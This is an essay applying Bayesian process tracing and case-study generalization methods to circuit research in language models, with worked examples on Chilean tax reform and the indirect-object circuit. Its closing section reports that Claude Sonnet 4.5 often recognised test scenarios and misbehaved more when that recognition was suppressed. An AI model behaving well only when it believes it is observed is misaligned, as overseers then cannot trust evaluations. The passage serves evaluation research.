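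The third step requires care in defining the finding. If a minister tells an interviewer that a speech changed the vote, the finding is that the minister said so, and the researcher asks how likely the minister would be to say it under each explanation. A circuit researcher could likewise record "patching this head moved the logit difference by 2" instead of "this head matters".

With two findings, the calculation is

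$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(H_2\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H_1)}{P(E_1\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H_1,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid H_2,E_1)}$$

The last ratio depends on how likely the second finding is once the first is known. Two findings are dependent in this sense if knowing one changes the probability of the other, even if neither causes the other. Suppose an urn holds two red marbles and one black one, and someone draws two without looking. The first is red with probability 2/3. If the second is black, the first must be red, although the second draw can't have influenced the first.

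Fairfield and Charman recommend expressing each ratio as a weight of evidence in decibels:

$$W=10\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

On this scale the researcher can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. A negative weight favours the rival.

| Weight | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become | The same change in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 2 | 67% | Just noticeable |
| 6 dB | 4 | 80% | Clearly noticeable |
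| 10 dB | 10 | 91% | About twice as loud |
| 20 dB | 100 | 99% | About four times as loud |
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 99.9% | From a quiet bedroom to a conversation |

They suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence. Bennett's "smoking gun" has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which falls far short of that. The comparison with sound makes the scale easier to remember, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably tell 20 decibels of evidence from 30.

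### A Chilean tax reform

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, applied the procedure to a case from Fairfield's fieldwork. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for certain shareholders, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition held a majority in the senate and had long defended the subsidy, but voted to abolish it.

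Fairfield's explanation is that the president left the opposition no way to refuse without losing votes. Its candidate in that year's presidential election had blamed the government for Chile's inequality, and the president publicly challenged the opposition to help abolish the subsidy within 24 hours. The analysis compares this with three rival explanations. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged consensus. The opposition's wealthy supporters may have had less to lose, since a 1998 reform had closed the subsidy to newcomers. Or the parties may have followed the material interests of the median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate.

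The table gives the weight of each finding, in decibels, for Fairfield's explanation over each rival.

| Finding | Institutions | Supporters' interests | Median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sources: the right had blocked abolition several times before | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Government sources: the president's challenge forced the right to agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Finance ministry source: earlier talks with business had failed | 26 | 30 | 26 |
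| Right-wing adviser: legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Right-leaning newspaper: the candidate's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Right-wing deputy: the party agreed in order to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

With equal priors, the closest rival ends with a probability of about three in a trillion. A sceptic who begins 50 decibels against Fairfield's explanation still ends 65 decibels in favour of it.

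Half the entries in the table are exactly 30 decibels. Fairfield and Charman first estimated how likely each finding was under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how much less likely it was under the others, using 30 where the difference seemed strong. So the totals mostly count how often they judged a finding to be strong evidence. The exercise still changed some judgements. In an earlier analysis using the four process-tracing tests, Fairfield had treated the government sources' account of the challenge as strong evidence and the earlier failures to abolish the subsidy as weak evidence. Comparing the findings against one rival explanation at a time largely reversed this.

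To test how much the result depended on their numbers, they calculated how strong a prior against Fairfield's explanation would make it only as probable as its closest rival. The prior would have to be 115 decibels. This fell to 68 decibels when they divided most of the likelihood ratios by 10, and to a little over 40 when they divided them by 50. The conclusion can therefore hold despite large errors in the individual numbers.

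But these checks keep the list of explanations fixed. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the challenge may have combined with the supporters' declining interest in the subsidy, but their analysis assumes only one mechanism operated. A combined explanation would predict most of the same findings, so the evidence wouldn't count against it by anything close to 115 decibels.

They also repeated the analysis with the findings in a different order, which should not change the results. They would have accepted a discrepancy of about a factor of two, but at first the results for some hypotheses differed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted the likelihoods in both versions until the results agreed. This made the numbers consistent, but not necessarily correct.

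One of the estimates seems to count the same coincidence twice. If institutions explain the vote, the story in the newspaper is false, and it is very surprising that such a story circulated on the right. Once the press has reported it, hearing it from a deputy is much less surprising. Fairfield and Charman raise the likelihood of the deputy's statement only slightly, to 0.005%, because they find it improbable that a false story would emerge and then spread. But the newspaper report already shows that the story emerged, so only its spread is still uncertain. If the likelihood were 1%, the deputy's statement would count 7 decibels against institutions instead of 30. The total would still be 133 decibels, so the conclusion wouldn't change, but the same mistake could change the conclusion in a case with less evidence.

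### An invented circuit

The example below, including all its numbers, is invented. Suppose ablating an attention head makes a model less likely to complete a sentence with the correct name. A researcher considers three explanations:

- H1: the head copies the correct name to the output.
- H2: the head raises the score of every name in the prompt.
- H3: the head does neither, and ablating it matters only because this disturbs later layers.

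The researcher gives the hypotheses equal priors and collects three findings. The third finding uses a gentler ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over similar prompts instead of with zero.

| Finding | H1 | H2 | H3 | Weight for H1 over H2 | Weight for H1 over H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation makes the correct name less likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 dB | 0 dB |
| The head's output shows copying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 dB | 9.5 dB |
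| The effect persists under a gentler ablation, given the first finding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 dB | 9.0 dB |
| Total, before rounding the entries | | | | 5.6 dB | 18.6 dB |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.648, 0.18 and 0.009. Dividing each by their sum, 0.837, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.77, 0.22 and 0.01.

A paper would probably present the ablation as its main result, but the ablation is not evidence against H3, which predicts it as strongly as H1 does. All the evidence against H3 comes from the two follow-up experiments. H2 is still a serious rival, because none of the findings is much less likely under H2 than under H1.

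The 77% also depends on which explanations are on the list. Suppose a colleague points out that the head might only pass on a name that an earlier head selected. If this explanation has the same prior as the others and fits the three findings as well as H1 does, the probability of H1 falls to 44% without any new data.

With the original three explanations, the researcher must now choose between two further experiments. The first checks whether the head leaves the score of the other name in the prompt unchanged. The second uses yet another kind of ablation to see whether the effect persists.

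| Experiment | Chance of passing under H1, H2, H3 | H1 if it passes | H1 if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other name's score is unchanged | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 96% | 28% |
| The effect persists under another ablation | 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 | 79% | 56% |

H1 would remain the most probable hypothesis whatever the new ablation showed. A change in the other name's score would make H2 the most probable, at 71%, so the researcher should measure that score first. Another ablation is a good test against H3, but H3 is no longer the main rival.

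### Ten results or one?

A researcher can easily produce many patching results that are nearly the same. Suppose a patch changes the model's answer as expected, a result with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. That result is worth 1.8 decibels in favor of H1. The researcher repeats the experiment with nine other sentence templates and gets the same result each time. If the ten results were independent, they would be worth 17.6 decibels, enough to raise the probability of H1 from even odds with H2 to 98%.

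But a head that behaves one way in "John gave a drink to" will probably behave the same way in "John handed a book to", whichever explanation is true. If, once the first result is known, each repeat has a 99% chance of success under H1 and 98% under H2, the nine repeats add only 0.4 decibels in total, which brings the probability of H1 to 62%.

The same repeats could be more useful against H3. If damage to later layers depends on the wording, a second success might have only a 50% chance under H3, and would then add 3 decibels of evidence against it. A repeat adds more when the rival hypothesis gives a reason to expect a different result.

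Fairfield and Charman advise treating similar information from similar sources as one finding. In the Chilean case they combined statements by the president and a finance ministry official, who had presumably discussed the reform with each other. A circuit researcher could likewise treat the average over 500 prompts as one precise finding.

### The dispute over the method

Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluded that Bayesian process tracing currently "introduces more bias than it corrects for on numerous dimensions". Zaks questioned whether the order of evidence is irrelevant in practice, and whether the method stops researchers from inventing explanations to suit the data or favouring the one they already prefer. Zaks also complained that the method's advocates gave too little practical guidance and did not explain what happens when someone applies it wrongly. The reordering exercise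 in the Chilean case supports part of this criticism, because two experienced users at first got results that differed by orders of magnitude, although in probability theory the order doesn't matter.

Bennett and colleagues replied that critics had misunderstood the method, particularly the rule that hypotheses must be mutually exclusive. The rule allows rivals to share causes, as long as only one of them can be the full account. Zaks also worried that researchers would have to compare every pair of hypotheses for every finding, which means 45 comparisons for ten hypotheses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, answers that nine are enough, because comparing each of the other hypotheses with the same one also shows how they compare with each other. In the circuit example, H1 leads H2 by 5.6 decibels and H3 by 18.6, so H2 leads H3 by 13.

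Zaks answered in 2022 by trying the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. The three hypotheses, which had equal priors, were that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, and that Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam committed the murder.

| Finding | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
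| Receipts place Bertrand at a restaurant elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off papers near the scene | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Posterior probability | 7.7% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

Zaks found this result frightening. The calculation gives a 92% probability of a conspiracy, although no evidence links the two men to each other or either of them directly to the killing.

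The conspiracy leads "Adam alone" by only 10.8 decibels, far short of 30, and the whole lead comes from the voicemail. Zaks notes that the voicemail would be less surprising if the victim often ran such errands. If its likelihood under "Adam alone" were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of a conspiracy would fall to 67%. The equal priors also give the conspiracy, a rather specific plot, a one-in-three chance before any evidence. If its prior were 2% and the others had 49% each, its final probability would be 33% with the original likelihoods.

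The best argument for writing out the calculation is that it makes the assumptions behind the alarming figure easy to find. But someone who saw only "92%" would be badly misled, as Zaks feared. A posterior probability should therefore come with the likelihoods and priors that produced it, and with a check on the least certain of them.

Zaks also struggled with likelihoods that seemed unrelated to the hypothesis. Estimating how probable the receipts are if Adam acted alone requires guessing how often Bertrand eats out. This guess cancels out when comparing "Adam alone" with "both", because the receipts are equally probable under each. It matters in a comparison with "Bertrand alone", where the answer also depends on whether Bertrand might have given his credit card to a friend to create an alibi.

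The method's supporters recommend using it selectively. Bennett knows of nobody who wants researchers to publish a formal analysis of every piece of evidence, and he expects most researchers to use the logic informally or calculate weights for only a few findings. The formal analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases. Fairfield and Charman found that a day or two of teaching the method was not enough, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it improved. They expect numbers to help most when scholars disagree, because scholars can then see whether they differ over priors, background assumptions or a particular finding.

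### Deriving the numbers from a model

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs instead derive the likelihoods from a causal model. In their 2015 version, each case belongs to one of four types, according to how its outcome would respond to a treatment. The researcher uses correlations across many cases and clues from within some of them to learn how common each type is. Their book *Integrated Inferences* (2023) develops the use of causal models further, and its chapter *Bayesian Answers* applies the same updating to correlational data and to process tracing.

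Fairfield and Charman find this approach cumbersome for explaining a single case. Nobody can observe a case's type, because a country either had the reform or didn't, and the type carries no information about the mechanism. Humphreys and Jacobs try to avoid arbitrary likelihoods by putting priors on how informative each clue is, but the researcher has to justify those priors instead.

The objection about unobservable types largely does not apply to neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt with a head intact and with it ablated, observe whether the head helps, harms or makes no difference to the answer, and then easily count the prompts of each type. But the objection about mechanisms still applies, because H1, H2 and H3 could all produce the same counts.

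### What test networks can and can't supply

According to Fairfield and Charman, natural scientists trust a large amount of weak evidence only when they understand how their instruments err, and qualitative social science rarely meets that condition. Circuit researchers can do better by running their tests on networks whose mechanisms they know. They might build some networks in which a head copies the correct name and others in which it raises the score of every name. The share of each kind that passes a test would then give them a measured likelihood instead of a guess.

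This answers much of the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, but showing that a likelihood is very small requires many networks. If a false explanation never passes in 100 independent trials, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true explanation passes 90% of the time, the researcher can then claim about 15 decibels for a pass. Claiming 30 decibels would take roughly 3,000 networks with no false passes. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and her co-author assigned 30 decibels nine times by judgement.

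Test networks also help when pieces of evidence depend on each other. If researchers run two tests on the same set of networks, they can count how often both succeed under each explanation instead of imagining how one result changes the likelihood of the other. The order of the findings doesn't matter, because the joint counts are the same either way. New experiments also ease the worry that an explanation was invented to fit the data. Although a historian can't rerun the Chilean election, a researcher who thinks of H2 halfway through a study can test it on fresh prompts.

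Nobody can build a test network for an explanation that nobody has thought of, so the assumption that the list is complete is as uncertain as before. Priors also remain a problem. Researchers could estimate them from how often earlier studies found copying heads, but published circuits are not a random sample.

The measured likelihoods may also not apply to the network researchers want to explain. Compiled circuits passed every test set by Shi and colleagues, but no circuit from an ordinary trained model passed them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct explanation passes a test 90% of the time in compiled networks but only 30% of the time in trained ones, and that a wrong one passes 10% of the time in both. A researcher who applied the compiled-network rates to a trained network would count a failure as 9.5 decibels against the explanation, when it should count as only 1.1.

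## What does one circuit show about other inputs and other models?

A test that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones, and findings about one circuit may not generalize either. A circuit that explains how GPT-2 Small picks a name in one kind of sentence may not explain how it handles other kinds, or how another model does the task. Political scientists who study a single revolution face the same problem, and their answer depends on the kind of general claim they want to make.

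### Claims that one case can support

One case can establish an existence claim, such as Lindsey and colleagues' claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme. The same case refutes the claim that language models never plan. More cases would add nothing to either conclusion, but both depend on the finding about Haiku being correct.

Neither conclusion establishes how common planning is. That requires statistical generalization, which Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, describes as estimating an average effect across a population. The methodologist Robert Yin contrasts it with analytic generalization, in which researchers use a case to support or revise a theory, then use the theory to work out where else to expect the result. He sees a case as more like an experiment than like one survey respondent. A further case is then a replication, for which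 the theory may predict either the same result or a different one for a stated reason. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models were a replication of the second kind, because they lacked induction heads, as the theory implied.

Case-study researchers mostly want what Bennett calls contingent generalizations, which apply only to cases that share certain features. Researchers can often identify those features from the mechanism. For example, a voter whom every standard theory predicted would choose candidate A might choose B and explain, "B is my sister-in-law." The explanation is convincing but covers very few voters. Darwin studied only a few species, but natural selection should apply to every living thing. The two explanations differ in reach because the features a case must have for the mechanism to operate, its scope conditions, are rare among voters and common among living things.

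In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) reasons similarly about induction heads. He expects them to be widespread because they track sequences of tokens, which every language model has to predict. A circuit for sentences with two names and a gift has a narrower use. But usefulness is only a rough guide to how widespread a circuit will be, since nobody can yet list the conditions under which training produces a given circuit.

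### Choosing the case

Random selection is unbiased, but any particular sample of only a few cases can be badly unrepresentative. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) simulated random selection with a variable that ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. They drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 samples of five. The sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 for the large samples and about 0.128 for the small ones.

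They recommend deliberate selection instead, and describe seven strategies. They don't discuss neural networks, so the last column extends their scheme by analogy.

| Strategy | What the researcher picks | Possible counterpart among language models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits a known pattern | A model that performs as well as its size predicts |
| Diverse | Cases that cover the full range | The smallest, a middling and the largest model of a family |
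| Extreme | A case with an unusual value | The model that learns most from examples in its prompt |
| Deviant | A case that departs from a known pattern | A model that fails a task others of its size can do |
| Influential | A case that strongly affects the estimated pattern | The one very large model in a study of scale |
| Most similar | Cases alike except in the factor of interest | Two models that differ only in their training data |
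| Most different | Cases that share the factor and the outcome but little else | Unrelated architectures that solve the same task |

In simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some selection strategies led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others. Most of the strategies also require knowledge of the wider population. For example, to find a typical country for a study of wealth and democracy, Seawright and Gerring fit a statistical model to many countries and look for one close to its prediction. No comparable survey of circuits exists, so nobody can say whether GPT-2 Small's circuits are typical.

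Researchers chose GPT-2 Small largely because it was convenient, being small, public and already well studied. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives similarly practical reasons for using the indirect-object task: the model gets some prompts right and some wrong, the answer is a single token, the template is easy to vary, and there is earlier work to compare with. These are sound reasons to study the task, but they give no grounds for expecting the same results in other models. Seawright and Gerring accept convenience as a reason for choosing a case, provided researchers work out afterwards how it compares with other cases.

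### What GPT-2 Small is an easy case for

The political scientist Harry Eckstein offered one way to make that comparison in 1975, when he argued that some cases are crucial for a theory. Failure in a most-likely case is damaging because the theory should succeed there if it succeeds anywhere. In a least-likely case, everything seemed to favour another outcome, so success is impressive. Bennett's example is that if even anarchist groups have hierarchies, hierarchy is probably common in social groups.

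Likelihood ratios show why the direction of the result matters. Suppose a claim holds either widely or narrowly, with these invented chances of success in a single case:

| Case | Chance of success if the claim holds widely | Chance if it holds narrowly | Success multiplies the odds of "widely" by | Failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Least-likely | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 2.4 |

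A model can be an easy case for one claim and a hard case for another. GPT-2 Small's performance on the indirect-object task is a most-likely case for the claim that language models perform tasks through small, readable circuits, because the model has only 144 attention heads and a three-step rule solves the task. Finding a partly readable circuit there is little evidence about a model hundreds of times larger doing something nobody can write down as a rule. The circuit's shortcomings are more informative, because failure in an easy case is a reason to expect difficulty elsewhere. The circuit failed its discoverers' own completeness criterion and all three of Shi and colleagues' tests.

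GPT-2 Small may have been an easy case for the claim that networks contain backup components, because its developers trained it with dropout, which could encourage backups. Its size alone would make it a hard case, since a small model should have little capacity to spare. The model that McGrath and colleagues trained without dropout was a better test, and it also compensated for ablations. On the question of whether layers routinely correct each other, GPT-2 is a deviant case among the model families that Patrawala and colleagues tested.

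### The objection from small numbers

Stanley Lieberson argued in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that comparing a handful of cases supports causal conclusions only under strict assumptions: causes always produce their effects, only one cause is at work, causes don't interact, and measurements contain no errors. Suppose one model has a certain circuit and another lacks it. If they differ in both size and training data, the comparison can't show which difference matters. If the circuit forms by chance in seven out of ten training runs, perhaps neither difference matters.

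King, Keohane and Verba raised related objections in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely read guide to research in political science. They rejected Eckstein's crucial cases because a single observation cannot show which of several possible causes was at work, and could itself be the result of chance or measurement error. They also doubted that process tracing could yield strong causal conclusions, because a process has many intermediate steps and the researcher has too few observations to tell which ones matter. They advised researchers to collect data on as many of a theory's implications as possible.

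Defenders of case studies reply that evidence from inside a case is not a small sample. A detective can recognise a smoking gun without investigating a hundred murders. Bennett adds that researchers can't use the usual statistical methods to draw conclusions from five or six cases with seven or eight possible causes, but in Bayesian reasoning one strong piece of evidence can favour an explanation over its rivals.

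This is a good answer to doubts about the explanation of one case, but it doesn't help extend that explanation to others, just as strong evidence that a butler committed one murder doesn't show how often butlers are guilty.

Causal comparisons are more secure within one neural network than between networks. Seawright explains that random assignment in an experiment on people balances the differences between groups on average, while matching similar cases does not guarantee this. A patching experiment needs no balancing, because the same network processes the same prompt twice with one value changed. Lieberson's worries about chance and uncontrolled differences therefore matter little within a network, although his worry about interacting causes still applies, as backup heads show. All his worries apply to comparisons between networks. For example, GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of research models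 from EleutherAI, differ in training data, architecture and much else, so a difference between their circuits has many possible causes.

### Carrying a mechanism to a new population

Biologists have the same problem when they test a substance on rats to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one part of it the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model, researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of how the substance works in humans, but with that knowledge they wouldn't need the rats. A further challenge, according to *Models and mechanisms*, is to justify the inference from rats to humans even when the two species differ in relevant ways.

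In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model organism, identify the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compare only those. Comparing a late stage can be especially useful because any important earlier difference should show up there.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells Steel's main example. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and exposed people have a higher risk of cancer. Running the decisive experiment on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the toxins down. The first phase was similar in all three species. In the second, mice detoxified the substance very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Rats and humans also matched at later stages. The toxin's by-product bound to DNA in rat liver cells,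 and the mutations that followed also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

A drug trial described in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* shows how a partial comparison can mislead. TGN1412 activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is identical in humans and the monkeys used for testing. The monkeys tolerated the drug, but volunteers who received one five-hundredth of the safe monkey dose had a catastrophic immune reaction. One suggested reason is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor and their monkey equivalents do not, so humans had an additional mechanism alongside the shared one.

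Rat experiments with compactin, the first statin, misled researchers in the other direction. Compactin blocks an enzyme that makes cholesterol, but it had almost no effect on the rats' cholesterol levels because their livers responded by making more of the enzyme. The drug later lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys.

Both failures can also occur in neural networks. A larger model may contain the same circuit as a small one plus another route to the answer, as with TGN1412. Or it may compensate when researchers ablate a component, making an important component look useless, as happened with compactin in rats. Comparing the shared stages would not reveal either problem. A researcher would also have to ablate the circuit in the larger model and see what the model can still do.

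Steel also offers a theorem, which *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) summarises. If a factor promotes an outcome in the model through mechanisms that never have opposite effects, and some members of the target population have the mechanism intact, the factor promotes the outcome in the target too. The condition about opposite effects often fails in language models. In GPT-2 Small, for example, negative name movers lower the score of the same name that name movers raise. Russo objects that the theorem also fails to achieve its goal, because different mechanisms could give a factor the same effect. Likewise, a head in a larger model could have the same patching effect as one in GPT-2 Small but do something different.

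The extrapolator's circle is less of an obstacle for networks than for people. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect a large public model and intervene on it, so studying the small model only saves effort. The circle matters more when the target is a company's private model or one that nobody has trained yet.

Political scientists have also adopted the method. In *Going beyond the single case*, Beach, Camacho and Siewert (2022) use it to check how far a claim about a process extends. They think this question has received less attention than whether the claim is true of the original case.

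### Other prompts

The most immediate generalization is to other prompts for the same model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. The algorithm discards any name that appears twice and outputs the remaining one. One variant adds a remark that Mary was happy before John hands over the drink, so both names appear twice and no name is left to output. In a second variant, "Mary" appears three times.

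They ran the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's confidence in "Mary" fell as the name was repeated, but the performance of the circuit alone barely dropped. Someone who looked only at the circuit's answers might conclude that it generalizes extremely well.

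Nainani and colleagues traced this success to how researchers isolate the circuit. The duplicate token heads detect repeated names. Only "John" is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes the route from the second "John" into these heads, and the test ablates the routes from all other words. The new prompts are hard because they repeat "Mary" too, but the ablation removes this information. The heads therefore detect only the repeated "John", and the later heads suppress that name. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

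Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits directly on the new prompts. The circuits they found included every head from the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The added connections were routes from the extra words. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its parts do, but the rule meant to summarise them applies more narrowly, because it makes the wrong prediction once a second name is repeated. The variants also stay close to the original template, so they are an easy test of whether the parts are reused.

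*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a finer method and finds more variation. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answers correctly, including the signals that make one head attend to a particular word. The circuits clustered by prompt format. For example, when the correct name came second in the opening pair, four heads marked it as the second item in a parallel pair, and a later head used that mark to find it. A circuit averaged over several formats may therefore list the right heads without describing how the model handles any one format. Researchers who report a task-level circuit could check for this by analysing each format separately.

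### Other seeds and stages of training

Before asking whether another model has "the same" circuit, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in two models. Trott lists five possible kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What a researcher would claim about the other model |
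|---|---|
| Functional | It has a head that does the same job |
| Positional | The head lies at a similar depth |
| Developmental | The head appears at a similar point in training |
| Relational | The head works with the same kinds of heads |
| Configurational | The head occupies a similar region of weight or activation space |

He tested two of these, position and development, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each, at 16 points in training. For every head he measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

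$$\text{score}=\frac{a_2+a_3+\cdots+a_n}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $a_i$ is the share of its attention that the token in place $i$ gives to its predecessor. In models of all four sizes, a head with a high score tended to appear after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Larger models developed such heads earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably more, especially between model sizes.

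The 95% is less striking than it sounds, because most of the 16 points come from the first 1,000 steps, largely before such heads form in any model. A curve that fits this flat stretch will fit well overall even if the seeds differ during the rise. Attending to the previous token is also simple and useful, so it is a most-likely case for a mechanism that recurs. Trott also points out that an attention pattern doesn't establish a head's function. Still, nine seeds per size make it possible to separate what training usually produces from what happened once, which a study of GPT-2 Small cannot do.

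Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed complete circuits, including the one for indirect objects, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that performed each function changed over time, but the algorithm they carried out stayed much the same. Hu and colleagues take such results as a reason to look for what stays constant and describe the mechanism at that level. They note a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, where individual features can change between training runs but the wider subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

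Biderman and colleagues (June 2026) use this to argue for studying how training produces circuits. If the neurons in a circuit keep changing, then even an accurate claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a detail of one model. An account of the training process could apply to every model that the same process produces, and it would also allow better experiments. In one study they cite, researchers noticed that a model's internal representation of syntax formed suddenly, just before its grammar improved. By changing when the representation formed, the researchers confirmed that it caused the improvement.

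Biderman and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained in similar ways differed even in their high-level mechanisms, and then behaved differently on unusual inputs. So when components vary between models, a researcher can't assume that the algorithm stays the same.

### From small models to large ones

Induction heads are the best test of whether a finding from small models holds in larger ones. Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence that these heads produce in-context learning in small models, but only correlational evidence for large ones. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They ablated both kinds in 12 language models. Performance on tasks learned from a few examples depended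 mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed during training.

This counts against extending the original claim to large models, but the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt focused mainly on accuracy on tasks set by examples. Induction heads could matter a great deal for the first and little for the second. The original claim's scope may therefore depend on the kind of in-context learning as well as the size of the model. The developmental finding also makes the two explanations harder to treat as rivals, since a head that later represents tasks may have needed to pass through an induction stage.

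Evidence for planning in rhymes is mixed outside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and others applied causal criteria for planning to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It completed the same rhyming task by improvising, and on programming tasks it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Steering the models at the end of a line changed both the next rhyme and the words leading up to it. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a plan, since a model can prepare for a sound such as "-ight" without having chosen a word. These results don't undermine the claim that the mechanism exists in Haiku, but they leave open how general it is.

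### Deciding whether two models share an interpretation

Interpreting every model separately would be slow, so Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without first describing either one's algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
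2. Check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times. If a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, treat the two as sharing an interpretation.

The score ranges from 0, when a model is always closer to its own variants, to 1, when it is closer to them half the time.

They first tested the score on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that ran the same program scored high. Pairs running different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

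For the indirect-object task, they relied on earlier findings that GPT-2 Small and Medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share another. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a higher score between one of the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 Medium.

A rival explanation is that models in a family resemble each other because they share training data and architecture, whatever algorithm they use. The networks built from programs make this explanation less likely, because their architectures varied even when the program was the same. But the best test would be to compare two models from one family that solve a task in different ways, or two from different families that solve it in the same way.

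Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher can understand how Pythia-2.8B does this task by interpreting only Pythia-160M. Their demonstration only partly breaks the extrapolator's circle, though, because to make the variants they had to know which components lay outside the circuit in both models. They took this from earlier studies of each model, so the method still requires someone to find the larger circuit, even if no one has to interpret it.

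### When only one model matters

A company deciding whether to release a model does not need to generalize to other models, because it can examine the internals and test the behaviour of the same model the public will use. It still has to generalize from the prompts it tested to the prompts users will send.

Testing many prompts covers only part of that step. If a model misbehaves on none of 3,000 test prompts, its true rate of misbehaviour on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At ten million prompts a day, that limit still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. It also doesn't apply to kinds of prompts that the test left out.

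Evidence about mechanisms can help if it shows why the model behaved well. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with that model, reports that the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. Its good behaviour in those scenarios may therefore have depended partly on believing it was being tested, which it would not always believe in ordinary use. Further tests of the same kind could not have supplied this evidence about scope. As with any steering experiment, the weight of the evidence depends on whether an equally strong but unrelated change has less effect.

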